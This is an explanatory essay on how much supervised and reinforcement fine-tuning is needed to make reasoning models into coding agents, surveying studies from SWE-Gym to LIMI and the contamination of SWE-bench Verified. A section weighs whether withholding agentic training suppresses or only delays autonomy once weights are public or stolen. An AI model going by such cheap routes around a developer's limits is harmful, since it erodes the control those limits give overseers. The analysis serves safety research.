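# How Much Training Turns a Strong Reasoning Model into an Agent

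## What is agent fine-tuning, and why does it matter how little is needed?

Agent fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model better at calling tools, reading their output, and continuing until it judges the task complete. It often starts from a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The training material is either a set of trajectories (full records of agent runs) or a set of tasks for the model to practise on. Much of the public research is about software, where a project's own tests make it easy to check whether the agent succeeded.

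The amount of training matters because it gives some evidence of where the skill comes from. If a few dozen examples turn a reasoning model into a competent agent, the model presumably had most of the skill already. Anyone with a copy of the model could also use that little training to add whatever autonomy its developer had left out.

### The agent loop

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug that let usernames end in a line break. It checked names against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` matches both at the end of a string and just before a trailing line break. The fix replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

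An agent starts with the bug report, a copy of the code and some tools. A program called the scaffold offers the model these tools, runs the ones it calls and returns the results. In *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent that Together AI built with the Agentica research team, the scaffold provides a command line, a search function, a file editor and a submit command.

In a run on the Django bug, the model might start by writing a brief thought (the check is probably in the login code) and calling the search tool on "UsernameValidator". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, a file called `validators.py`, to the text the model reads. This returned text is called an observation. The model opens the file, finds the same pattern in two classes, and runs a three-line script that confirms a name with a line break gets through. It edits both patterns, reruns the script, runs Django's existing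 tests in case the edit broke something, and calls submit. The output is a patch, a line-by-line list of additions and deletions.

A reasoning model that answers once gets the same bug report and can reason at length, but it writes its patch without opening the file. It has to guess where the pattern is, and it may fix one class and miss the other with no way to find out. Guessing might work for a one-character bug, but it is less likely to work for a bug that spans six unfamiliar files.

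Besides reasoning, an agent needs some mundane skills, such as writing well-formed tool calls and keeping track of a very long record. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, a project at the Allen Institute for AI to train coding agents cheaply, point out that a model without reliable tool calls cannot work as a coding agent, whatever else it can do. They add that coding trajectories often need 32,000 tokens of context or more (a token is a word or a piece of one).

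Turning a model into an agent is always a matter of degree. Even without special training, an ordinary chat model in a scaffold is an agent, though perhaps a bad one. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, already solved about 23% of a standard set of bug-fixing tasks before Together AI began training it.

### Where agentic data can enter

Developers train models in stages:

- **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model.
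- **Mid-training.** The developer continues in the same way on billions of tokens of selected material, such as code or long documents.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The model learns to reproduce good examples.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL).** The model makes its own attempts, and the training favours whatever scored well. Reasoning models get much of their ability here, on mathematics and coding problems with one question, one answer and one score.

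Agentic data, meaning text that records tool calls and their results over many steps, can enter at any of these stages. Pretraining text from the public web probably includes some terminal sessions and agent logs, and developers can deliberately add many more trajectories in mid-training. Published work on agent fine-tuning mostly deals with SFT and RL, which small teams can afford.

A model's maker may already have mid-trained it on agentic data, which complicates any claim that little fine-tuning is needed. If a team then trains the model on a hundred more trajectories, that number covers only the last part of its agentic training.

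### What the training adjusts

For SFT, a trajectory is one long string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$: the task, then thoughts, tool calls and observations in the order they occurred. Each token carries a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the recorded agent wrote the token and 0 if it came from the task description or from a tool. The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

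where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to each token, given everything before it. Lowering $L$ means making the recorded agent's thoughts and actions more probable. Tool outputs stay in the context, so the model learns to act on them, but the mask removes them from the score. Without it, the model would also learn to predict the contents of files and error messages, which the scaffold supplies anyway. In the Django run, the search call counts towards the loss and the search result does not.

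The recorded agent is usually a stronger model, called the teacher, and its performance roughly limits how well the model being trained, the student, can perform. Shen and colleagues say a student can outperform its teacher, but only slightly.

RL needs no teacher. Suppose the model tries the Django bug eight times and two of the patches pass the tests. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0. Together AI's method compares each attempt with the average of the other seven, so a passing attempt is 6/7 above average and a failing one 2/7 below. The update then makes the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable, again leaving out the tool outputs. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Together AI saw something like this on two other collections of tasks, where the model often failed every attempt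 and improved little. RL therefore needs a starting model that succeeds at least some of the time.

### Ways of counting "little"

Sample efficiency is how much training a model needs to reach a given level of performance, so a claim about it has to state the level. Shen and colleagues, for instance, trained agents to work on Django's code and found that matching the teacher there took about 8,000 trajectories if they all came from Django, and about 25,000 if they came from other projects. Training can also be measured in several units.

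| Measure | What it counts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories | Recorded runs to imitate | 8,000 for the Django specialist (Shen and colleagues) |
| Tokens | Total length of the training text | 3.3 million in a set of 78 trajectories |
| Rollouts | The model's own attempts during RL | about 102,000 (Together AI) |
| Distinct tasks | Different problems met in training | 4,500 (Together AI) |
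| GPU-hours | Processor time | about 9,200 (Together AI) |
| Dollars | Data generation plus training | $2,000 for a general coding agent (Shen and colleagues) |

These can point in opposite directions. The set of 78 trajectories sounds tiny, but they average 42,400 tokens each, and 78 × 42,400 comes to about 3.3 million. The same volume of text would hold some 6,600 question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens. (The part that the model learns to reproduce is smaller, if the trainers mask the tool outputs.)

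DeepSWE used no demonstrations at all, but it took many attempts and a lot of GPU time. Each of its 200 training steps used 512 rollouts, for a total of around 23 attempts at every task in the collection, and the run occupied 64 Nvidia H100 processors for six days. That is nearly ten times the 40 GPU-days that Shen and colleagues needed to generate their data and train their general agent. Their Django specialist used thousands of trajectories from a single codebase, so a large set of examples can still have very little variety.

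None of these figures includes the resources used to make the starting model or the teacher. That's the right way to count for someone who has just downloaded a model, since both already exist, and dollars and GPU-hours matter most to them. The numbers of tokens and distinct tasks are better evidence of whether the skill was already in the model, though a small number is only suggestive.

### SWE-bench Verified

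Many of the results on coding agents use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, including the Django username bug. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch must pass all of the tests, both those that failed on the old code because of the bug and those that already passed.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves in a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. DeepSWE had a pass@1 of 42.2% and a pass@16 of 71.0%, so it could solve many tasks that it didn't solve reliably. To benefit from the extra attempts, users need a way to pick out a correct patch. Together AI's best method for choosing among 16 attempts picked a correct one for 59% of tasks.

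The benchmark is no longer a useful measure of the strongest models. Anthropic reported 95.5% for its Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026) gives 96.0% for a model released that July. These scores are suspiciously high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently. Engineers found material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. OpenAI considers these faulty tasks, about 82 in total or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A model that scores 95% must pass most of them, and it is hard to see how it could without lucky guesses or some memory of the original fix.

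There is direct evidence that models memorized some of the fixes. When OpenAI's researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the identification number of the Django username task, it reproduced the fix, down to the line numbers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also recalled fixes to other tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

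OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. Scores on the public part of the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not publish task-by-task labels for either audit, and that developers still advertise their scores, now with footnotes about memorisation.

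Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 drops SWE-bench Verified but keeps SWE-bench Pro. It also adds newer tests, including FrontierSWE v2, which has 34 projects that the strongest models often work on for close to 20 hours each, and a set of 113 newly written tasks that is confusingly also called DeepSWE. Grading remains a problem, as Anthropic found hidden tests in the new DeepSWE that rejected valid solutions.

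Older scores on SWE-bench Verified are still useful, but only for comparing one model before and after fine-tuning. The same faulty tests affect both scores. If the starting model was already trained on fixes from the web, it had that exposure both before and after fine-tuning. Scores of 23% and 42% are also well below the ceiling. Shen and colleagues chose the benchmark in 2026 partly because many other methods have scores on it and researchers understand its distortions better than those of newer tests.

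The comparison works only if everything except the training stays fixed. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which carries the label "Flawed", reports that upgrading the scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Shen and colleagues' agent scored 49.5% with a 32,000-token context and 54.2% with a 64,000-token context, without any additional training. With 500 tasks and a score near 42%, a single run also has a standard error of about two points, so small gains may be due to chance.

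Contamination may not cancel out completely, either. Before fine-tuning, a model might have partly memorized a fix but make errors in the tool calls needed to submit it. Fine-tuning that corrects those errors would then let the model use the memorized fix, and the gain would overstate how much better the model had become at fixing bugs it had never seen.

### Suppression and delay

Some people concerned with AI safety propose that developers build strong reasoning models without agentic training. Such a model could still help with hard questions, but people would decide what to do with the answers and carry out those decisions themselves. The proposal is weakest when the model's weights are public or stolen, because the developer can no longer control what further training the model gets.

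Withholding agentic training **suppresses** autonomy if people who hold the weights can't bring the model close to the level that full agentic training would have given it, or can do so only by spending about as much as the developer would have spent. If they can get close for far less, withholding only **delays** autonomy by the time it takes somebody to collect the data and run the training.

The natural measure is the performance gap between the withheld model and a fully trained version of the same model. Suppose the withheld model solves 20% of some set of tasks and the fully trained one solves 70%. Withholding has delayed autonomy if an outsider can raise the first model to 65% for $2,000, but has suppressed it if the model stays at 35% however much data the outsider adds. The result depends on the tasks. A cheaply trained model might match the fully trained one on short bug fixes but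 fail on day-long projects. Withholding would then have delayed autonomy on short tasks and suppressed it on long ones.

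## How well do models act after hundreds or thousands of demonstrations?

Before today's coding agents, two 2023 projects, FireAct and AgentTuning, made weaker models such as Meta's Llama 2 better agents by fine-tuning them on trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-4. Their tasks, like answering a question with a search engine or finding a product in a simulated shop, took a handful of steps, while fixing a bug in a real codebase takes dozens. Fixing a bug also requires a working copy of the project and tests that show whether the bug is gone, and at first nobody had published a collection of such tasks to train on.

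Most studies since then follow one recipe. Researchers gather bugs from projects outside SWE-bench, have a teacher model try to fix them, keep the trajectories whose patches pass the tests (rejection sampling), and fine-tune a student model on those. In 2025 the student was usually Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Because so many teams started from the same weights, their results are easier to compare than most. But Qwen2.5-Coder isn't a reasoning model, so the 2025 results show what demonstrations do for a fairly weak starting point.

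### From 491 trajectories to 8,209

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first public collection of real GitHub issues with working environments and tests for training, with 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects. The teachers, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 491 successful trajectories, as many as the budget allowed, averaging about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. The scaffold was OpenHands, an open-source program that gives the model a command line and a file editor and lets it plan its own work. Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved from 7.0% to 20.6%.

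The model may mostly have learned from the 491 trajectories how to run the loop by itself, because it could already fix far more bugs in a scaffold that left it less to plan. Moatless Tools, which leads the model through a fixed workflow, let it solve 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, without fine-tuning. In OpenHands it solved 3.0% of the same tasks before fine-tuning and 15.3% after. Even then, it didn't run the loop very well. It repeated the same action three times in a row on 23.8% of the Verified tasks, down from 29.4% before fine-tuning.

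Pan and colleagues also tried to improve the model without more teacher data. They had the fine-tuned model attempt the training tasks, added 868 of its successful attempts to the 491 demonstrations, and trained the original model on the mixture. The score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%, so at this level of skill, at least, training on the model's own successes did not replace learning from a better teacher.

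In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) got around the shortage of tasks by building them from code changes. For each fix, they found or generated tests that failed without it and had a language model write the bug report. These synthetic reports seem to work about as well as real ones. A model trained on 400 trajectories from synthetic reports scored 27.8%, compared with 28.0% for 400 from real reports. Trained on all 3,321 trajectories, which came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 32B model reached 34.4%.

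The same team trained models on 100 to 3,200 trajectories to see how the score grew. A 14B model from the same family levelled off at around 800. The 32B model was still improving at 3,200, though more and more slowly, and Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to its greater capacity. When they removed the teacher's written thoughts from the data and trained on the actions alone, the 32B model's score fell by four points.

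Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, created bugs with a program that breaks working projects. It makes changes such as deleting a loop or having a language model rewrite a function, and keeps any change that makes a test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successes per task, for a total of 5,016 trajectories, because repeated solutions to easy tasks made the student worse. The student used SWE-agent, another widely used open-source scaffold, and solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 33.4 points more than before training.

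In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model on 8,209 trajectories from real issues in a far more varied set of projects, and its score rose from 6.4% to 38.0%. Yang and colleagues' model had scored higher, at 40.2%, with less training data. One reason is that Zeng and colleagues used weaker teachers. They collected trajectories from eight models, with OpenAI's o3-mini supplying the most, and none solved much more than a fifth of the tasks. They also tested in OpenHands, while the 40.2% came from SWE-agent. When they ran both models in OpenHands, the one trained on the larger set scored 6.8 points higher, which puts Yang and colleagues' model at about 31% there. Zeng and colleagues saw no sign that the gains from more data were running out.

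It's less clear whether every trajectory has to pass the tests. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, to produce 17,000 unchecked trajectories and 2,300 that passed tests. In its comparison of training methods, 1,000 passing trajectories improved a student model more than a larger unfiltered set did. The best 32B model solved 34.0% of SWE-bench Verified with 30 turns per task, and 36.6% with 75 turns and more room for text.

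### The large sets of 2026

The same starting model can reach much higher scores. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score from 6.2% to 57.8% by SFT alone. Their teachers were MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, two Chinese open-weight models. They ran the teachers three to twelve times on each issue and discarded the issues that were always or never solved. A version trained on randomly chosen successes scored 54.2%, so this selection added 3.6 points.

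Song and colleagues plot the score as training grows from 0 to 60,000 samples, and describe a rise that flattens after 48,000. The plot probably counts repeats, because they had only 12,567 trajectories after filtering and trained for five epochs (passes over the data), which comes to about 62,800 samples. If so, the flattening begins near the end of the fourth pass. The plot would then show that a fifth pass over the same demonstrations adds little, but not how a model would score after training on 48,000 different ones.

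In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general model without instruction training, on about the same amount of data, and it scored 62.4%. A 72B version scored 66.0%. The data came from OpenSWE, their collection of 45,320 tasks from 12,800 projects. GLM-4.7 tried every task four times, and the team kept the correct trajectories from the tasks it solved once or twice, about 13,000 in all. Building and filtering the collection cost around $1.47 million, but the environments are now free to download.

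Fu and colleagues began with a base model, so some of the improvement probably has little to do with acting. A base model still has to learn to follow instructions, and it learns this from the trajectories as well as how to act. The 32B model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, rose from 61% to 91%, and it also improved at mathematics.

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) used more than ten times as many trajectories. The teacher, Alibaba's large coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, generated 258,134 trajectories, of which 155,144 passed the tests. The student was Qwen3-32B, the reasoning model that DeepSWE also started from, and it reached 59.4%.

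Together AI's figure of 23.0% is probably the model's starting score, which would make the gain about 36 points. The company describes the result as "23.0% above the base model", which would mean a start of 36.4%, but the same model solved about 23% before its DeepSWE training.

Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained on more trajectories than any of these other teams. In *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, they collected 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages, about half of them with the teacher's reasoning included. Their best model solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified. It started from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. That model was already a capable agent that solved 51.6%, so about 200,000 demonstrations added only ten points.

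The general-purpose model of the same family, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, is a better guide to what the data can do. It rose from 22.0% to 56.0% after training on the half of the data without written reasoning, passing the 51.6% of Alibaba's own coding version, which has the same size and design. This is about as close as these studies come to testing what happens when a developer withholds its specialised coding training, because outsiders started from a version without that training and closed the gap with the version that had it. The comparison is imperfect because the outsiders had newer teacher models than Alibaba had when it trained its model, and they aimed at this kind of task.

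| Study | Starting model | Teacher | Trajectories | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Jain and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,321 | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | eight models | 8,209 | 6.4% | 38.0% |
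| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.6 | 12,567 | 6.2% | 57.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | GLM-4.7 | about 13,000 | – | 62.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 17,000 unchecked, 2,300 checked | 6.6% | 36.6% |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | about 23% | 59.4% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-122B | about 100,000 | 22.0% | 56.0% |
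| Ahmad and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489 | 51.6% | 61.7% |

### The log-linear curve

Several of these teams found that the score grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training. If $n$ is the number of trajectories,

$$\text{score}(n) = a + b\,\log_2 n$$

Since $\log_2 n$ goes up by one whenever $n$ doubles, each doubling adds $b$ percentage points. On such a curve, going from 500 trajectories to 1,000 helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. Nobody has firmly explained this pattern, but a plausible explanation is that the first demonstrations teach what every run needs, such as the format of a tool call, while later ones mostly teach rare situations.

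Two results from Yang and colleagues give a worked example. Besides their main model, they trained one on just 500 trajectories, to compare their tasks with earlier collections at the same size, and it scored 28.2%. The main model scored 40.2% with 5,016. So

$$b = \frac{40.2 - 28.2}{\log_2(5016/500)} = \frac{12.0}{3.33} \approx 3.6$$

Each doubling of the number of trajectories adds about 3.6 points. At that rate, going from 40.2% to 60% would take about 5.5 more doublings, from 5,016 trajectories to about 225,000.

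That estimate is very unreliable, partly because each score has a standard error of about two points, which makes the difference between them uncertain by about three. The line would reach 60% at about 800,000 trajectories if the true difference were 9 points instead of 12, and at about 105,000 if it were 15.

The teacher also changed between the two data points. The 500 trajectories came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which solved 33.6% and 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent. Most of the 5,016 came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 58.2%. Some of the 12-point gain must come from the better teacher, so the effect of quantity alone is probably smaller than 3.6 points per doubling. If students can't do much better than their teachers, this student might never have reached 60%, because its teacher hadn't.

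A line through two of Jain and colleagues' scores, about 28% with 400 trajectories and 34.4% with 3,321, is flatter than Yang and colleagues' line. It rises by only about 2.1 points per doubling and would not reach 60% until well past ten million trajectories. Yet Fu and colleagues passed 60% with around 13,000, where Yang and colleagues' line predicts 45%. For 155,144 trajectories, that line predicts 58%, close to the 59.4% Together AI achieved. But Together AI used a different student, teacher and scaffold, so the match looks like a coincidence.

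The formula also predicts impossible scores at both extremes. In the example, $a$ is about −4, so the predicted score for a model trained on a single trajectory is below zero. With enough trajectories, the predicted score exceeds 100%. The formula can only describe the middle of the range, for one student learning from one teacher in one scaffold.

Fu and colleagues fit straight lines to the score against the logarithm of training steps. The lines fit well, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 for two sizes of model in two scaffolds, and the researchers saw no levelling off. But like Song and colleagues, they passed over their data five times, so the later steps mostly repeat trajectories the model has already seen. The fit therefore doesn't quite show how the score changes with more demonstrations.

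The flattening in Song and colleagues' results may be consistent with the steady rise in Fu and colleagues'. Going from 48,000 samples to 60,000 is only a third of a doubling, which at 3.6 points per doubling should add about 1.2 points, less than the standard error of a single score. A logarithmic curve also looks flat towards the right when drawn on a linear axis, so it would take a run several times longer to tell a real plateau from a slow climb.

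### Starting model, context, scaffold and teacher

Among the studies described here, the best score for a 32B student of the Qwen2.5 generation rose from about 40% in 2025 to about 62% in 2026, while the number of training trajectories rose from 5,000 to 13,000. That increase in trajectories is about 1.4 doublings, which would add 5 points at the rate in the worked example. Something other than the number of trajectories must explain most of the remaining gain of roughly 17 points.

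Song and colleagues used the same **starting model** as the 2025 studies, so it wasn't the cause, or at least not the main one. The starting model can matter less than its initial score suggests. Ahmad and colleagues trained the general and coding versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same trajectories without written reasoning. The coding version was almost 30 points ahead before training. Afterwards it was 1 point ahead in their version of OpenHands and about 7 ahead in their version of SWE-agent. A large set of demonstrations can apparently supply most of what the general version lacked, at least on this benchmark.

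The context limits used in training have risen a great deal. In Together AI's list of public datasets, Jain and colleagues' trajectories are limited to 20,000 tokens and Yang and colleagues' to about 33,000. Song and colleagues trained with up to 80,000 tokens, and Fu and colleagues with up to 128,000. The median trajectory in Together AI's own set is 38,000 tokens long, so more than half wouldn't have fitted into the older limits. A model trained only on short runs gets little practice at recovering from mistakes late in a task. Longer limits also help during testing. Song and colleagues' models kept improving as the cap on turns rose from 25 towards 125, while most of the 2025 agents had to stop after 100 turns or fewer.

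The choice of **scaffold** can shift a score by as much as several doublings of data would. The largest gap is for Yang and colleagues' model, which scored 40.2% in SWE-agent and roughly 31% in OpenHands. Student models learn the tools and output formats of the scaffold in their training data, and Ahmad and colleagues found that switching scaffolds lowered scores by about 1 to 5 points. The difference for Fu and colleagues' 32B model was 2.6 points. Its OpenHands score of 59.8% is the fairest to compare with Together AI's 59.4%. In that comparison, Fu and colleagues' 13,000 trajectories did as well as Together AI's 155,000.

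The remaining factors are the **teacher** and the tasks it works on. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were far weaker agents than the open models that replaced them as teachers. Song and colleagues measured GLM-4.7, which later taught Fu and colleagues' students, at 66.2% in their own scaffold. A student at 62.4% is within four points of that, so more trajectories from GLM-4.7 might not add much, whatever the curve predicts. No study in the group changes the teacher while keeping the tasks, student and limits fixed, so there is no good estimate of how much the better teachers contributed.

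To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 produce trajectories on an older collection, SWE-rebench, and applied the same filter and training as for OpenSWE. The 32B student scored 50.2% in SWE-agent with the older tasks and 62.4% with OpenSWE. That 12-point difference is as large as the gain Yang and colleagues got from ten times more data. However, SWE-rebench has fewer than half as many usable tasks, so quantity may account for part of the gap. For the 72B student, the gap was only 2.6 points.

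### What a few thousand trajectories buy

The first few hundred demonstrations produce most of the gain. Yang and colleagues' first 500 added about 21 points, and the next 4,500 added 12, partly because the teacher was better. A few thousand trajectories from the teachers of 2024 and early 2025 were enough to train an agent to fix between a third and two fifths of the benchmark's bugs. With newer teachers, longer contexts and more careful selection, around 13,000 trajectories were enough for about three fifths. For someone who has only the weights of a coding model, three fifths is now the relevant figure, since the teachers have open weights and the trajectories are increasingly free to download. Shen and colleagues' agent came close to it, at 54.2%, on a small academic budget.

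These agents are still not very reliable. Together AI's model solved 59.4% of the tasks on a single attempt and 78.6% at least once in 16 attempts. For Pan and colleagues' model, the two figures were 20.6% and 42.8%. Much of the gap between a demonstration-trained agent and a better one comes from tasks that the first can solve, but not consistently.

Student models trained on rejection-sampled demonstrations have seen almost no examples of work that stays focused on the task for hundreds of steps. Rejection sampling removes every task that the teacher couldn't finish, and teachers fail more often on long ones. Most of the successes that Song and colleagues collected took between 20 and 60 turns, and they dropped the few that ran past 100 turns or 80,000 tokens.

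Keeping some failures in the training data may help with this. Ahmad and colleagues found that training on all trajectories, including those that produced a wrong patch, worked better than training only on successful ones. For the model that acts without written reasoning, the score rose from 57.7% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 49.6% to 57.1% on a benchmark in other programming languages. They suggest that failed runs show the model more of the complicated situations it will meet. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who got better results from a small checked set than from a larger unchecked one. But Ahmad and colleagues used much stronger teachers, whose failures may contain plenty of sensible work, and their full set was also larger than the set of successful trajectories.

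The students are further behind their teachers on harder tasks. Ahmad and colleagues' best model went from 28.4% to 36.8% on SWE-bench Pro, while its two teachers score around 54% and 55%. It trails both by at least 17 points, whereas on SWE-bench Verified it trails the weaker one by about 10. Together AI warns that its data mostly covers bug fixes, so the model may be worse at adding features. In open datasets like this one, the user speaks only at the beginning, so the model gets no practice at changing course when interrupted partway through a task.

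## Can fewer than a hundred well-chosen examples be enough?

Most teams that train agents on demonstrations collect many and filter out the bad ones. In September 2025, researchers in China reported that training on 78 trajectories produced a better agent than training on 10,000, because people had carefully chosen the tasks and worked through each one with the teacher model. They called the result LIMI, for "Less Is More for Intelligent Agency". If they are right, anyone with a model's weights could make it more autonomous with a few people and a few weeks of work.

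### From LIMA to LIMI

The idea comes from work on chat assistants. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompts and answers, which they picked from online sources or wrote themselves. In 43% of comparisons, people judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's. The paper's Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

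Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to mathematics in *LIMO*. They narrowed tens of millions of problems down to 817 hard ones with long, careful solutions. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5% to 57.1% on the AIME, a difficult American school competition. An older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B, reached only 10.0% after training on the same examples. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's pretraining, which included better mathematical text and code and so had already taught it much of the mathematics.

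### Making the 78 trajectories

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to agents, using 78 tasks. Sixty came from the real work of software developers and researchers. For the other 18, the team had GPT-5 turn code changes from popular GitHub projects into several thousand requests that a user might make. Four PhD students in computer science checked these requests for quality, and the team picked the 18 that best fitted its two areas, collaborative programming and research.

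Four PhD students then worked through all 78 tasks with GPT-5 as the agent. They used SII CLI, a command-line program that members of the team had helped to build, and repeated each task until a run succeeded. The recordings include the students' feedback and clarifications, so the model is trained on examples of a user who intervenes partway through. The longest trajectory has 152,000 tokens, and the 78 trajectories together contain more than four times as much text as the 1,000 examples in LIMA.

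The starting model was GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters from the Chinese company Zhipu. Fine-tuning raised its score on AgencyBench, a test of long programming and research tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The score averages three measures. The share of requirements met at the first attempt rose from 37.8% to 71.7%, and the share of tasks completed within three rounds rose from 47.4% to 74.6%. The third measure, which is higher when the model finishes in fewer rounds, rose from 50.0% to 74.2%. The average score of a smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, rose from 17.0% to 34.3%.

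Xiao and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5 on three public sets of trajectories. The table's last column is a simple mean of the scores they report on seven other tests of programming, scientific computing and customer service.

| Training data | Samples | AgencyBench | Mean of seven other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (GLM-4.5) | 0 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
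| AFM web agent | 7,610 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| AFM code agent | 10,000 | 47.8 | 38.0 |

The lead over the 10,000-sample model is 25.7 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues describe it as 53.7 percentage points, but 53.7% is the relative gain.

### What the LIMI comparison can't separate

Two of the three larger sets made GLM-4.5 worse on AgencyBench than it was with no further training, so beating them is weak evidence that careful selection can replace quantity. More likely, those sets were a bad match for the test. They come from other groups, cover other kinds of work and presumably use other tools, while the 78 trajectories come from SII CLI, the same command-line program that the models used on AgencyBench. A fair comparison would vary only the quality or only the number of examples, for instance by training on 78 ordinary recordings from SII CLI or on 780 good ones.

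**GLM-4.5 was already an agent before it was fine-tuned on the 78 examples.** Xiao and colleagues describe it as a model for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks that makes successful tool calls 90.6% of the time, and they count it among the models that depend on large-scale data synthesis. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air probably had similar earlier training but was a much weaker agent. After the same fine-tuning, it still scored about 11 points below GLM-4.5's score before fine-tuning.

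**The gain is much smaller on the seven other tests**, where the mean rises by only 3.4 points. Most of that comes from two customer-service simulations, one for an airline and one for a shop, so there is some sign of better tool use beyond the training tasks. But the 260-sample set, which looked worst on AgencyBench, also improved both of those scores, and it is about two points behind LIMI on the seven tests.

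Xiao and colleagues report a much larger rise on these tests, from 43.0% to 57.2%, because their average also includes the three AgencyBench measures. Their figure for LIMI also seems to be wrong. The ten scores average 43.0% for GLM-4.5, as they report, but 54.0% for LIMI.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the seven tests without SII CLI, and LIMI's advantage nearly disappeared. GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7% and LIMI 49.7%. Both models scored higher without the program, GLM-4.5 by 6.5 points and LIMI by 4.2. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the tools help LIMI by 7.2 points, but they compare an average that includes AgencyBench with one that doesn't. A fair amount of what GLM-4.5 learned from the 78 trajectories may have been how to work in SII CLI.

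Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *AgencyBench* when they tested stronger models in several scaffolds. Models tended to do best in their maker's own scaffold or in one that suited them, which the paper calls a "home-field advantage".

**The benchmark is small, and its authors also made the training data.** The version of AgencyBench that Xiao and colleagues used has ten tasks, each with three to eight steps. All fifteen of its authors also co-wrote LIMI. The people who chose the 78 training tasks therefore knew very well what the benchmark required, though that isn't improper. Li and colleagues have since expanded the benchmark to 138 tasks in 32 scenarios. Their main results cover nine models, not including LIMI.

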